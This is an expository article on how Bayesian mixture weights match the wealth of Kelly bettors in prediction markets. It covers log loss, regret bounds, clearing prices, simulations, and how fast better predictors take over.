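# Bayesian mixture updating as wealth dynamics among competing predictors

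## Mixtures, bets and the measures used to compare predictors

A Bayesian mixture combines the forecasts of several predictors into one. A predictor is anything that assigns probabilities, such as a scientific hypothesis, a weather model or a racetrack bettor. Each predictor assigns a probability to the next observation, and the mixture takes a weighted average of those probabilities. Once the observation arrives, Bayes' rule moves weight toward the predictors that had given it a higher probability. The central question about such mixtures is which predictors come to determine the shared forecast.

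Statisticians treat competing predictors as hypotheses with posterior probabilities, while economists treat them as traders with wealth. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) proved in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* that when all bettors in a market follow the Kelly staking rule, their wealth changes exactly as posterior probabilities do. Following the work in either field requires a few definitions from both.

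### Mixtures and Bayes' rule

Let each predictor i carry a weight wᵢ, with all the weights positive and summing to one. If predictor i gives probability pᵢ(y) to an outcome y, the mixture's probability for y is

p(y) = w₁p₁(y) + w₂p₂(y) + … + wₙpₙ(y).

When y occurs, Bayes' rule replaces each weight by

new wᵢ = wᵢ · pᵢ(y) / p(y).

A predictor's weight before the observation is its prior probability, and its weight afterward is its posterior probability. Since the divisor is the mixture's probability for the observed outcome y, a predictor gains weight exactly when it gave y a higher probability than the mixture did.

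For example, two weather predictors, A and B, might start with equal weights. Every day A gives rain a probability of 0.8 and B gives it 0.4, so the mixture's first forecast is 0.6. If it rains, A's weight rises to 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.6, or two thirds, and the mixture's forecast for the next day rises to 0.67. If the day stays dry, A's weight falls to a quarter and the next forecast to 0.5. The mixture adapts only through its weights, because A and B never change their forecasts.

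The rule compares predictors only with one another. A rainy day doubles the ratio of A's weight to B's, because 0.8 is twice 0.4, regardless of the other predictors in the mixture or the true chance of rain. A poor predictor among worse ones will therefore end up with most of the weight. A predictor that gives probability zero to something that then happens loses all its weight permanently, because later updates can only multiply that zero.

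### Log loss, relative entropy and regret

Log loss scores a single forecast as minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, measured in nats. A forecast of 0.8 for rain has a log loss of 0.22 nats if it rains and 1.61 nats if it does not. The logarithm suits repeated forecasting because the probabilities of successive outcomes multiply, so their logarithms add, and a predictor's total log loss measures how improbable the whole record was under its forecasts. Log loss also fits Bayes' rule, since each observation shifts the logarithm of the ratio between two predictors' weights by the difference between their log losses.

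Log loss depends on luck as well as on accuracy. Relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, averages the luck out. It is the expected extra log loss from forecasting with one distribution when another is true:

D(true, forecast) = Σ true(y) · ln [true(y) / forecast(y)].

If the true chance of rain is 0.7, A's forecast of 0.8 has a relative entropy of 0.028 nats from the truth and B's forecast of 0.4 has one of 0.184, so A is much closer. Relative entropy is zero only when forecast and truth agree, but it is not an ordinary distance, because the order of its arguments matters. Forecasting 0.5 when the truth is 0.9 loses 0.37 nats on average, while the overconfident forecast of 0.9 when the truth is 0.5 loses 0.51.

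Regret can be calculated without knowing the true distribution, which is often unknown and may not meaningfully exist. A predictor's regret is its total log loss minus that of a stated benchmark on the same observations. Over two rainy days, the mixture of A and B forecasts 0.6 and then 0.67, for a total loss of 0.92 nats, against 0.45 for A, so its regret against A is 0.47 nats. Its regret against B is −0.92 nats, so a regret figure means little unless the benchmark is named. A standard result of learning theory, which Beygelzimer and colleagues extend to betting markets, limits the mixture's regret against any of its members to at most ln(1/w), where w is that member's starting weight. For A, this limit is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however long the sequence runs and even if an adversary chooses the outcomes.

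### Betting from a common pot

In parimutuel betting, all stakes go into one pot, and those who backed the winner share the pot in proportion to their stakes. Joseph Oller, a Spanish entrepreneur, invented the system in 1867, according to Freeman and Pennock's *An Axiomatic View of the Parimutuel Consensus Wagering Mechanism*, and racetracks still use it.

Suppose Ann bets $30 on the first of two horses, Ben bets $10 on the same horse, and Cara bets $60 on the second. The pot holds $100. If the first horse wins, each of the $40 bet on it returns $2.50, so Ann collects $75 and Ben $25. If the second wins, Cara collects $100. The track takes no cut, so total wealth stays the same whichever horse wins.

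A pot of this kind also sets prices. A claim to one dollar if the first horse wins costs 40 cents, because 40 cents staked on that horse would return a dollar. The same claim on the other horse costs 60 cents. The two prices sum to one, as probabilities do, and can naturally be read as the market's forecast.

How well that forecast uses the bettors' beliefs depends on how they stake their money. Freeman and Pennock give an example with four bettors who put the chance of an event at 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 and have $1, $1, $3 and $6 to spend. To maximise expected payoff, each bets everything on whichever side looks underpriced. The price settles at 0.60, the third bettor's belief, although the money-weighted average of the four beliefs is 0.67. Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale, who first analysed this equilibrium in 1959, had already noticed that its odds can fail to reflect some bettors' beliefs.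 The bettors would have to follow a different staking rule for the price to average everyone's beliefs.

### Kelly's rule

Staking everything has a worse defect when bets are repeated. Blume (2011), in the lecture slides *Wealth Dynamics in Competitive Markets*, considers a bettor who makes fifty bets, each with a 2/3 probability of doubling the stake and a 1/3 probability of losing it. Staking everything each time multiplies expected wealth by 4/3 per bet, so the expectation after fifty bets is 1.77 million times the starting sum, which no other plan exceeds. But the bettor ends with nothing unless all fifty bets win, which has a probability of about 1.6 in a billion, so the entire expectation comes from that one case.

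Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, found the alternative while working on a problem in communication theory. Kelly imagined a gambler who hears the results of baseball games over a noisy private wire while bets are still open at the old odds, and asked how fast the gambler's money could grow. If the gambler stakes a fixed fraction f of current wealth at even odds, then W wins and L losses leave (1 + f)^W · (1 − f)^L times the starting wealth. Take the logarithm and divide by the number of bets, and the law of large numbers does the rest: the share of wins settles at its probability. In Blume's example, growth per bet therefore tends to

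(2/3) ln(1 + f) + (1/3) ln(1 − f).

This is the expected logarithm of the factor by which one bet changes the bettor's wealth. It peaks at f = 1/3, where wealth typically grows about seventeenfold over the fifty bets. Larger stakes lower the growth rate, which turns negative above about 62% of wealth. The bettor's fortune then tends to zero even though every bet is favourable.

Kelly uses the logarithm because winnings are reinvested, so wealth multiplies, and logarithms turn products into sums. He was explicit that it has nothing to do with how much pleasure money gives. In his counterexample, a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week and no reinvestment should put the dollar on whatever has the highest expected return. The case for the rule is about the long run, and Kelly granted that in a game with a fixed last round the best stake depends on how the gambler compares being broke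 with possessing a fortune.

Maximizing expected log wealth has very strong long-run guarantees. Kelly compared only bettors who divide their money in fixed proportions. In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), Breiman let rivals change their stakes based on everything that had happened so far, and proved that none of them ends up infinitely ahead of the bettor who maximizes expected log wealth. A rival whose betting does not come to resemble that bettor's falls infinitely far behind. Breiman also showed that, apart from some special cases, no strategy reaches a distant wealth target sooner on average by more than a fixed number of bets. *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion* (Thorp, 1975) traces logarithmic utility to Daniel Bernoulli around 1730. Kelly and Breiman added a reason to choose it that did not depend on anyone's tastes.

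For a claim that costs q and pays 1 if an event happens, a bettor who believes the event has probability p > q should spend the fraction

f = (p − q) / (1 − q)

of current wealth on it. The numerator is the amount by which the bettor thinks the claim underpriced. A bettor who shares predictor A's belief in rain, 0.8, and faces a price of 0.6 spends half. If it rains, the half kept back plus the payout comes to 4/3 of the original wealth; if not, half remains. (A bettor whose belief lies below the price buys the opposite claim instead, spending the fraction (q − p)/q.)

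The bettor can also place the same bet by staking everything, with 80% on rain and 20% on no rain. Rain then returns 0.8/0.6 = 4/3 and a dry day returns 0.2/0.4 = 1/2, as before, because part of the two stakes cancels out and acts as cash in hand. In this form, the rule is to divide one's wealth among the outcomes in proportion to their believed probabilities. The bettor can ignore the posted odds, as Kelly remarked with some surprise. This no longer holds if the track takes a cut, because cancelling bets then cost money.

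A Kelly bettor with mistaken beliefs accumulates wealth more slowly than one who knows the true probabilities. Blume shows that the shortfall in growth per bet is at most the relative entropy of those beliefs from the truth. The two are equal when each outcome has its own bet. In that case, someone who bets according to B's forecast of 0.4 when the chance of rain is 0.7 forgoes 0.184 nats of growth a day.

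### Arrow securities and complete markets

Economists break bets down into Arrow securities, assets that each pay 1 in one outcome and 0 in every other. A dollar on the first horse in the pot above amounts to two and a half Arrow securities at 40 cents each. They are named after the economist Kenneth Arrow, whose *The Role of Securities in the Optimal Allocation of Risk-bearing* (1973) reprints a paper first read at a Paris colloquium in May 1952.

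With one Arrow security for every outcome, a trader can assemble any pattern of payoffs. To receive $5 if the first horse wins, $2 if the second does and nothing if the third does, the trader buys five of the first security and two of the second. A market that allows this is called complete. QuantEcon's online lecture *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets* describes it as one in which people can trade every conceivable risky security. In an incomplete market, a trader may be unable to profit from a more accurate forecast because no available contract lets them bet on it. Suppose the only contract on offer pays if either the first or the second horse wins. A trader who knows better than anyone which of those two is faster, but agrees with the crowd about the third horse's chances, cannot profit from that knowledge.

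Outside the racetrack, treating prices as probabilities requires one more condition, because people will pay extra for an asset that pays off when everyone is poor, however likely they think that outcome is. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, therefore assume that total consumption is the same in every outcome. If all traders then share one belief, the prices of the Arrow securities, scaled to sum to one, equal that belief.

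### How economists came to the question

Economists first argued about selection among firms. Critics had pointed out that real firms do not calculate the way textbook profit maximizers do. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) proposed dropping the assumption that firms maximize profit and treating the economy as a mechanism that selects among them, whatever their motives or foresight. *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a study of Alchian's early career, traces the emphasis on uncertainty to military systems analysis at the RAND Corporation. Alchian claimed only that selection favours firms that do better than their actual competitors, much as a footrace has a winner even when every runner is slow. Bayes' rule has the same limitation, since it only reweights the predictors already in the mixture.

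In 1953 Milton Friedman made the bolder claim that economists may safely assume surviving firms maximize returns, because firms that fail to do so lose resources. Later writers often credit him with the corresponding argument about investors' beliefs in asset markets, but Blume and Easley think this is wrong and attribute it to Paul Cootner and Eugene Fama in the mid-1960s. In Fama's version, sophisticated traders recognize when a price is above its true value and trade against it. Cootner's version comes closest to a mixture. He wrote in 1964 that if some group of traders forecast stock prices consistently better than average, "they would accumulate wealth and give their forecasts greater and greater weight", and so pull the price toward the true value.

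None of this had been proved. The economist Tjalling Koopmans had objected in 1957 that anyone who appeals to a process of selection ought to model the process. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, report that the objection was well founded for firms, because prices change as capital moves between firms, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. Whether the objection holds for traders depends on whether the market is complete. The main results on which traders survive are in Blume and Easley (2006), *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*

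## Why Kelly bettors' wealth moves like posterior probability

Suppose a market consists entirely of Kelly bettors, who bet each round on whether an event will happen. Bettor i owns a share wᵢ of the total wealth and gives the event probability pᵢ. A claim that pays 1 if the event happens costs q, and a claim that pays 1 if it doesn't costs 1 − q. The price q settles where the bettors' orders balance.

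### The clearing price

Beygelzimer and colleagues find the balancing price from the Kelly formula. A bettor whose forecast lies above the price spends the fraction (pᵢ − q)/(1 − q) of their wealth on the claim. At q apiece, that buys

wᵢ(pᵢ − q) / [q(1 − q)]

claims. A bettor whose forecast lies below the price spends the fraction (q − pᵢ)/q on the opposite claim. At 1 − q apiece, that buys

wᵢ(q − pᵢ) / [q(1 − q)]

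of those. One claim of each kind together cost 1 and pay 1 whatever happens, so the market can pay its winners without profit or loss only if the bettors buy equal numbers of both. The two expressions share a denominator, which cancels. What remains is the condition that the terms wᵢ(pᵢ − q), added over all the bettors, come to zero. Since the shares sum to one,

q = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

The price is the average of the bettors' forecasts, weighted by wealth. A Bayesian mixture computes its forecast the same way, using prior probabilities as the weights. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe their proof as a simplification of an older one by the economist Mark Rubinstein.

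### From payoffs to Bayes' rule

A bettor above the price keeps the fraction 1 − (pᵢ − q)/(1 − q) of their wealth in hand, which simplifies to (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − q). If the event does not happen, that is all they have left. If it does happen, they also collect on their claims, and their wealth is multiplied by

(1 − pᵢ)/(1 − q) + (pᵢ − q)/[q(1 − q)] = pᵢ/q.

The same algebra gives the same two factors for a bettor below the price. In every case, wealth changes by the probability the bettor gave to what happened, divided by the price of what happened. Putting in the clearing price gives, when the event happens,

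new wᵢ = wᵢpᵢ / (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ).

This is Bayes' rule with wᵢ as the prior probability of predictor i.

When an outcome is settled, a Kelly bettor's wealth is multiplied by pᵢ/q, however the price q was set. If other kinds of gamblers join the market and push the price away from the average forecast, the ratio between any two Kelly bettors' fortunes still changes by the ratio of the probabilities they gave that outcome, because q cancels. Beygelzimer and colleagues noticed this in simulations, where the Kelly bettors in a mixed crowd still redistributed wealth among themselves by Bayes' rule.

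### A shorter route

The proof takes only a few lines using an equivalent form of Kelly's rule, in which each bettor stakes all their wealth, a fraction p on the event and 1 − p against it. At prices q and 1 − q, these stakes multiply the bettor's wealth by p/q if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it does not, the same two factors as before. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) treat the familiar Kelly formula as the two-outcome case of this split in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*

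Suppose all the bettors bet this way into a common pot, and their wealth sums to 1. Bettor i stakes wᵢpᵢ on the event, so the total staked on it is q = w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ, which is also its price in parimutuel betting. If the event happens, its backers share the pot in proportion to their stakes, and bettor i's wealth becomes wᵢpᵢ/q. This is Bayes' rule, with wᵢ as bettor i's prior weight and pᵢ as the probability bettor i gave the event. The same argument works for more than two outcomes.

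Splitting wealth by belief is the best strategy for a bettor with logarithmic utility. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) describes Kelly's original scheme as a game in which a gambler, Alice, divides her wealth among the horses and an adversary, Bob, sets the odds at 1/q(y) for each horse y. If Alice stakes the fraction b(y) of her wealth on horse y and it wins, her wealth is multiplied by b(y)/q(y). Under her own beliefs p, her expected growth is Σ p(y) ln[b(y)/q(y)]. Choosing b = p beats any other split by Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/b(y)], the relative entropy D(p, b), which is never negative. This difference doesn't depend on Bob's odds, so a Kelly bettor can ignore them.

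In this form, wealth depends only on the stakes. If Alice assigns an event probability 0.8 but bets as though it were 0.6, her wealth changes like that of a predictor whose forecast is 0.6.

### One round in numbers

Suppose three bettors forecast 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 and own 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 of the money. The price is

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.47.

| Bettor | Forecast | Wealth before | Wealth if the event happens | Wealth if it does not |
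|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.200 | 0.340 | 0.075 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.532 | 0.472 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.300 | 0.128 | 0.453 |

The Kelly formula gives the same figure for the first bettor. They should spend (0.8 − 0.47)/0.53, or 62.3%, of their wealth on the claim. They therefore spend 0.1245 on 0.265 claims at 0.47 each and keep 0.0755. If the event happens, they have 0.0755 + 0.265 = 0.340. The second bettor buys another 0.060 claims, for a total of 0.325, and the third bettor spends 0.172 on 0.325 of the opposite claims at 0.53 each, so the orders balance.

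The second bettor has half the money, but little of it changes hands because their forecast of 0.5 is close to the price. Most of the money that does change hands goes from the third bettor to the first. If all three keep their forecasts, the price for the next round rises to 0.56.

The first two bettors end up with the same total wealth whether they bet separately or pool their funds. Together they own 0.7, and their wealth-weighted forecast is 0.586. A single Kelly bettor with that wealth and forecast would have 0.7 × 0.586/0.47 = 0.872 after the event, the sum of their separate results. A bettor may therefore itself be a mixture that reweights its own hypotheses by Bayes' rule, since the outer market's update depends only on that bettor's wealth and overall forecast.

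### Why the market stays close to its best bettor

The regret bound quoted earlier follows from the same factor. Write L for the market's total log loss over a sequence of rounds and Lᵢ for bettor i's. Each round multiplies bettor i's share by the probability they gave to the outcome, divided by the market's. Multiplied over the whole sequence, those factors come to

final share of i = wᵢ · e^(L − Lᵢ).

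Nobody can own more than all the money, so the right-hand side is at most 1. Taking logarithms,

L − Lᵢ ≤ ln(1/wᵢ).

The argument uses no probability theory, so the bound holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. Bettors can also change their forecasts from round to round by any method. With 100 bettors who start with equal wealth, the market's total log loss exceeds the best bettor's by at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. With a million bettors, the limit is only about 13.8 nats.

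The equation before the inequality is more informative than the bound because it gives the market's regret against bettor i exactly, as the logarithm of the factor by which i's share has grown. In the round above, the first bettor's share grew from 0.2 to 0.340 when the event happened. The logarithm of that growth factor is 0.53, which equals the market's log loss of 0.755 minus the bettor's 0.223. The regret reaches the bound only when bettor i ends up with all the wealth.

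The equation also implies that, over a whole sequence, a market of Kelly bettors can have a lower total log loss than most of its members, but never a lower one than the best of them. If the market's loss were lower than every bettor's, every share would have shrunk, which is impossible because the shares sum to one.

A Kelly bettor's wealth tracks log loss, and other measures of accuracy can rank forecasters differently. Gu and colleagues give an example with three outcomes whose true chances are 10%, 10% and 80%. The market prices them at 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, and a forecaster gives them 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04. The forecaster is slightly closer to the truth on the quadratic score, which adds up squared errors, but loses 28% of the stake on average by betting according to these probabilities. Gu and colleagues attribute the loss to the Kelly rule treating the forecast as the truth. A simpler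 explanation is that the forecaster's expected log loss is higher than the market's (2.73 nats versus 2.09), mostly because the forecaster gave only 4% to the most likely outcome. Before fees, a Kelly bettor with a lower expected log loss than the market makes money on average, because expected wealth grows at least as fast as expected log wealth implies.

### A hundred stubborn bettors

Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors who each started with 1% of the money. Each bettor drew a belief at random between 0 and 1 and never changed it. The event's true probability was 0.5 in every round. Over 150 rounds, the price stayed very close to the share of rounds in which the event had happened so far.

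After 15 rounds with 10 successes, they plotted each bettor's wealth against that bettor's belief. The points fell on the curve of a Beta distribution with parameters 11 and 6. A Bayesian who begins with every value of an unknown probability equally likely arrives at this same distribution after seeing 10 successes in 15 trials. The reason is simple. Every success multiplies a bettor's wealth in proportion to p, and every failure in proportion to 1 − p, so after 15 rounds wealth is proportional to

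p¹⁰(1 − p)⁵,

in whatever order the results came. With very many bettors the next price would be the average of that distribution, 11/17 or about 0.65. This is a little below the observed two thirds because some money still sits with bettors who hold middling or low beliefs.

The simulation illustrates the theorem more than it tests it, since the close fit follows from the arithmetic, but it does show how luck affects wealth. After 15 rounds, the richest bettors held beliefs near two thirds and had about 3.4 times their starting wealth. A bettor who held the true value, 0.5, had only about 1.5 times theirs. This happened because the evidence was misleading by chance, even though the updates correctly followed Bayes' rule.

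### What the proof assumes

The match between Kelly bettors' wealth and posterior probability depends largely on logarithmic utility. He and Treich (2017), in *Prediction market prices under risk aversion and heterogeneous beliefs*, prove that when traders share one utility function, the price equals their mean belief if and only if that function is logarithmic. With another function, the price can be far from that mean. Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi (2023), in *Condorcet Markets*, use an example with five equally rich traders whose beliefs are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. If the traders are Kelly bettors, the price is 0.52. If they maximize expected money, the price is 0.40, so the more likely outcome differs between the two markets. They show that the second market always favours the same outcome as a simple majority vote, while the Kelly price also depends on how confident each trader is.

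Exponential utility breaks the link between wealth and posterior probability in another way. *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (2022) studies traders who deal one after another with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price. If the traders have exponential utility, the price settles at the geometric mean of their beliefs. These traders risk the same sum whether rich or poor, so past winnings give them no extra influence on the price, and the price does not follow Bayesian updating.

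The size of the stakes also matters. If everyone staked half the Kelly amount, the first price would be the same, but too little money would change hands afterward for wealth shares to match posterior probabilities. Andrew Critch derived the same Bayes' rule reweighting without assuming logarithmic utility, for agents with different goals who agree on an efficient joint policy.

The proof also treats bettors as price-takers, who trade at the going price without considering their own effect on it. In the example above, the first bettor's orders raise the price from 0.39 to 0.47. A bettor who foresaw this would order less to keep the price down. The proof further assumes that bettors don't learn from the price. Otherwise the third bettor, who forecasts 0.2, might take the price of 0.47 as evidence that the others know something. If everyone reasoned that way, there might be no trade at all.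 Both assumptions are strong for people, but they hold for hypotheses in a statistical mixture, which don't act strategically or learn from one another.

Money must also stay in the system. Beygelzimer and colleagues assume an auctioneer who matches orders and takes no profit, and their regret bound depends on total wealth staying at 1. Real exchanges charge fees and quote a higher price to buyers than to sellers. On Kalshi and Polymarket, the largest prediction markets, a large order also moves the price against the trader. Gu and colleagues cite a leaderboard that turns AI models' forecasts into trades. Every model on it lost money, although several forecast better than the market by standard scores. Trading costs may explain some of those losses, but the three-outcome example shows that a forecaster can win on a standard score and lose money even without them.

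Finally, the bets have to resolve. Money staked on a question that nobody ever settles stays tied up and teaches the market nothing. Partial news is enough, though. Suppose bettors have staked on three horses and then learn only that the third has lost. Claims on the third horse become worthless, and the prices of the other two rise in proportion until they again sum to one. If q(E) is the earlier combined price of the first two horses and pᵢ(E) is bettor i's earlier combined probability for them, the bettor's holdings are now worth

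wᵢ · pᵢ(E)/q(E).

This is Bayes' rule applied to the news that one of the first two won. If every bettor conditions their beliefs on this news, nobody needs to trade, because each already holds the right claims at the new prices.

### When nobody bet on the outcome

Bayes' rule breaks down if every predictor gave probability zero to what happened, because it then divides zero by zero. In betting terms, the predictors have staked all their wealth and none holds a winning claim, so the money in the common pot belongs to nobody and the next forecast is undefined. A critic may object more broadly that staking everything on the outcomes they foresee makes sense for a group of predictors if one of them is sure to be exactly right, but often none is, and then it is unclear why anyone would bet so recklessly.

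The breakdown occurs only if every predictor with money gives the outcome zero probability. If just one of them gives it positive probability, the price stays above zero and that predictor takes the whole pot when the outcome occurs. Airiau and colleagues remark that a price of zero cannot occur in equilibrium, because buyers would find a nearly free claim irresistible. That holds as long as some trader thinks the event possible.

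Even when all bettors are certain that an event will not happen, the Kelly rule does not require them to risk bankruptcy. The price of a claim on the event is then zero, and the opposite claim costs 1 and pays 1. Buying the opposite claim and keeping cash give the same expected log wealth, because the bettors give no weight to the only case in which the two choices differ. If the event happens, the buyers are ruined and the cash holders lose nothing. If everyone keeps cash, their wealth shares stay the same, which seems fair when all the predictors made the same mistake.

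The regret bound holds even if every predictor is wrong, which weakens the broader complaint. The mixture's cumulative log loss still stays within ln(1/wᵢ) of the best predictor's, where wᵢ is that predictor's initial weight. But the mixture cannot correct flaws that all the predictors share. In the extreme case, if they all assign zero probability to an outcome, so does the mixture.

The simplest way to guard against that case is to give a small share of wealth, say 0.001, to a broad predictor that spreads its stakes over every possible outcome. If the other predictors are treated as one pool with a share of 0.999, the regret bound limits the extra log loss relative to that pool to ln(1/0.999), or about 0.001 nats over the whole sequence. But when an outcome occurs on which the others staked nothing, the broad predictor ends up with all the wealth and the others stay at zero permanently.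 The mixture can still make forecasts, but its weights no longer show which of the other predictors had done well.

A second remedy preserves that record by having each predictor reserve some of its probability for outcomes not on the list. When such an outcome occurs, each predictor keeps the amount it reserved. If all reserved the same fraction, their relative shares do not change.

The third is to stop treating observations as certain. Under a rule named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, an observer who is only confident to degree r that the event happened updates the weights by

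new wᵢ = wᵢ · [r · pᵢ/q + (1 − r) · (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − q)].

In market terms, a claim on the event pays r and the opposite claim pays 1 − r. If every predictor had ruled the event out and the observer is 99% sure that it happened, the claims against it still pay 1%, which is enough to preserve the predictors' relative shares. All three remedies require someone to decide beforehand how much room to leave for surprise or error, and the betting arithmetic doesn't determine how much.

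### Forecasts that change before the result

So far each predictor has made one forecast per event. Election and sports models revise theirs many times before the result is known, and it is not obvious how to score them. Beuoy (2026), in *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, proposes letting such models bet against each other throughout and using their bankrolls as the score.

In Beuoy's example, Bob and Alice estimate the home team's chance of winning a basketball game at the start of each quarter. Bob's estimates are 80%, 50%, 50% and 80%, and Alice's are 50%, 50%, 80% and 80%. The home team wins. Because both give the same four estimates in a different order, they tie on average log loss and on the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between forecast and result. They tie even though Alice settles on 80% a quarter earlier than Bob.

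Alice and Bob each start with $50. The first price is 65%, and Bob stakes $21.43 on the home team. When Bob lowers his probability to 50%, agreeing with Alice, the price also falls to 50% and his holdings are worth only $45. This change follows Jeffrey's rule, with the new price in place of r. In the third quarter, Bob bets against the home team while Alice backs it at a price of 66%. He loses again when he raises his probability to 80%, matching Alice's. He finishes with $40.55 and Alice with $59.45. The result of the game no longer affects their wealth, because two Kelly bettors who agree on the probability close out all their bets with each other.

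To make this work, Beuoy has to find the price when bettors already hold claims, whose value itself depends on the price. If bettor i has cash bᵢ and holds sᵢ claims on the event (negative if they have sold claims), their wealth at price q is bᵢ + q·sᵢ. Inserting that into the wealth-weighted average and solving for q gives

q = Σ pᵢbᵢ / (1 − Σ pᵢsᵢ).

With no existing bets, this is the original clearing price.

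Beuoy tested the method on a simulated game resembling volleyball, in which a side wins once it has at least 100 points and a two-point lead. In each of 10,000 games, a model that used side A's true chance of winning a point competed with an incorrect one. The table gives the share of games in which the correct model ranked higher under each score.

| Mistaken model | Bankroll | Log loss | Brier score |
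|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes 0.53 when the truth is 0.50 | 55.1% | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| Assumes 0.50 when the truth is 0.53 | 76.3% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Overreacts to the last ten points | 96.0% | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| Drifts at random | 74.4% | 57.6% | 58.3% |

The first two rows are less surprising than they look, because a model that assumes 0.53 always gives A a better chance than one that assumes 0.50. Its log loss, averaged over a game, is therefore better more or less whenever A wins. Average log loss thus mostly records who won, and A wins half the time when the sides are equal and about four fifths of the time when A is stronger. The bankroll also depends on the path the forecasts took. This helps most against models whose forecasts swing for no good reason, since they keep buying high and selling low.

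Carrying the bankrolls over from game to game gives a clearer advantage. Beuoy compared 110 pairs of correct and mistaken point probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55. After one game, the bankroll was a more accurate guide for 50 pairs and a less accurate one for 46. After five games, it was more accurate for 98 and less accurate for 11. After fifty, it was less accurate for two, with many ties.

In each of these tests, one of the two models was exactly right, which is the most favourable case for any Bayesian method. A model's mid-game score also depends on which models it competes against, because its bets are valued at the competitors' consensus price. If Bob had been right to drop to 50% and both bettors had later wrongly moved to 80%, he would have lost the same $9.45.

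## How fast the better predictor takes over

Each round multiplies the ratio of two Kelly bettors' wealth by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the outcome, because the price cancels. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) bases its analysis of competing traders on this ratio, since prices depend on everyone's wealth and that makes a single trader's wealth hard to follow. The ratio also shows how long a better predictor needs to take over.

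### Fixed forecasts

Suppose predictors i and j never change their forecasts, and every outcome is an independent draw from the same true distribution. After T rounds, the logarithm of their wealth ratio is its starting value plus T terms, each equal to ln[pᵢ(y)/pⱼ(y)] for that round's outcome y. By the law of large numbers, the average term tends to its expected value,

Σ true(y) · ln[pᵢ(y)/pⱼ(y)] = D(true, pⱼ) − D(true, pᵢ).

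The log ratio therefore grows at a steady average rate, equal to the difference between the two predictors' relative entropies from the truth, so the ratio grows exponentially.

Take an event with a true chance of 0.7, one predictor who forecasts 0.7 and a rival who forecasts 0.6. Each time the event happens, the ratio of the correct predictor's wealth to the rival's rises by a factor of 7/6. Each time it fails to happen, the ratio falls to three quarters of its previous value. The average change in the logarithm is

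0.7 × 0.1542 − 0.3 × 0.2877 = 0.0216 nats per round.

If the correct predictor starts with a thousandth of the rival's wealth, the wealth ratio must grow a millionfold before it is a thousand times richer. That is a gain of 13.8 nats in the log ratio, which takes about 640 rounds on average. The time varies widely, with a standard deviation of about 240 rounds, because a single round moves the log ratio by much more than the average of 0.0216 nats. If the two start with equal wealth, the rival is still ahead after 100 rounds in about one case in six.

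The wait depends heavily on how wrong the rival is.

| Rival's forecast (truth 0.7) | Gap per round, in nats | Average rounds from 1:1000 to 1000:1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.184 | 75 |
| 0.50 | 0.082 | 168 |
| 0.60 | 0.0216 | 640 |
| 0.65 | 0.0056 | 2,450 |
| 0.69 | 0.00024 | 58,700 |

For small errors, relative entropy grows with the square of the error, so halving the error roughly quadruples the wait.

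A small starting share matters much less, because the time to catch up depends on it only through its logarithm. A correct predictor that starts with a thousandth of the wealth of the rival at 0.6 catches up after about 320 rounds, and one that starts with a billionth catches up after about 960. A careless choice of prior weights therefore does a mixture little harm in the long run, provided that no good predictor starts with zero weight.

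Reweighting can make the mixture worse, because the predictor that takes over only has to be closer to the truth than the others. Suppose the truth is 0.7 and two predictors forecast 0.6 and 0.8. With equal weights, the mixture forecasts exactly 0.7. But 0.6 is slightly closer to the truth in relative entropy, by 0.0066 nats, so after about 1,050 rounds it typically has a thousand times the weight of 0.8, and the mixture forecasts about 0.6. Easley and colleagues note that a Bayesian with a finite list of hypotheses ends up putting all the weight on one of them, even when a blend would have earned more.

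Weight that builds up steadily also takes a long time to undo. If the true chance is 0.7 for 10,000 rounds and then changes to 0.6, the predictor that forecasts 0.7 has built up a lead of about 216 nats. The predictor that forecasts 0.6 now gains 0.0226 nats a round and needs another 9,600 rounds or so to catch up. The mixture keeps forecasting 0.7 for nearly all of that time. Easley and colleagues prove that a single change of this kind can leave a Bayesian with regret proportional to the length of the sequence, measured against a forecaster who knew when the change would come. They propose a modified update that keeps every weight from falling too low.

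The price cancels out of the comparison between two traders only if both are Kelly bettors. Massari (2017), in *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs*, gives an example in which a third trader reverses the order of the other two. The true probability is 0.5. One trader is a Kelly bettor who believes 0.6. The other believes 0.7 and is more risk-averse, with a coefficient of 5 compared with a Kelly bettor's 1. When only these two trade, the less accurate trader's share tends to zero. If a Kelly bettor who believes 0.5 joins them, this newcomer comes to own nearly everything and so sets the price. Relative to the newcomer, the trader at 0.6 loses 0.0204 nats a round, the full relative entropy. The trader at 0.7 has a relative entropy of 0.0872 nats but makes smaller bets, and so loses only a fifth of that, 0.0174 nats a round. Both shares tend to zero, but the less accurate trader's shrinks more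 slowly and ends up far larger than the other's.

### Ties

Two predictors can also be equally far from the truth, as when they forecast 0.4 and 0.6 for an event with a chance of 0.5. The ratio of the 0.6 bettor's wealth to the 0.4 bettor's is multiplied by 1.5 when the event happens and divided by 1.5 when it doesn't. The log ratio is therefore a random walk with equally likely steps of 0.405 nats up or down, and its average gain is zero.

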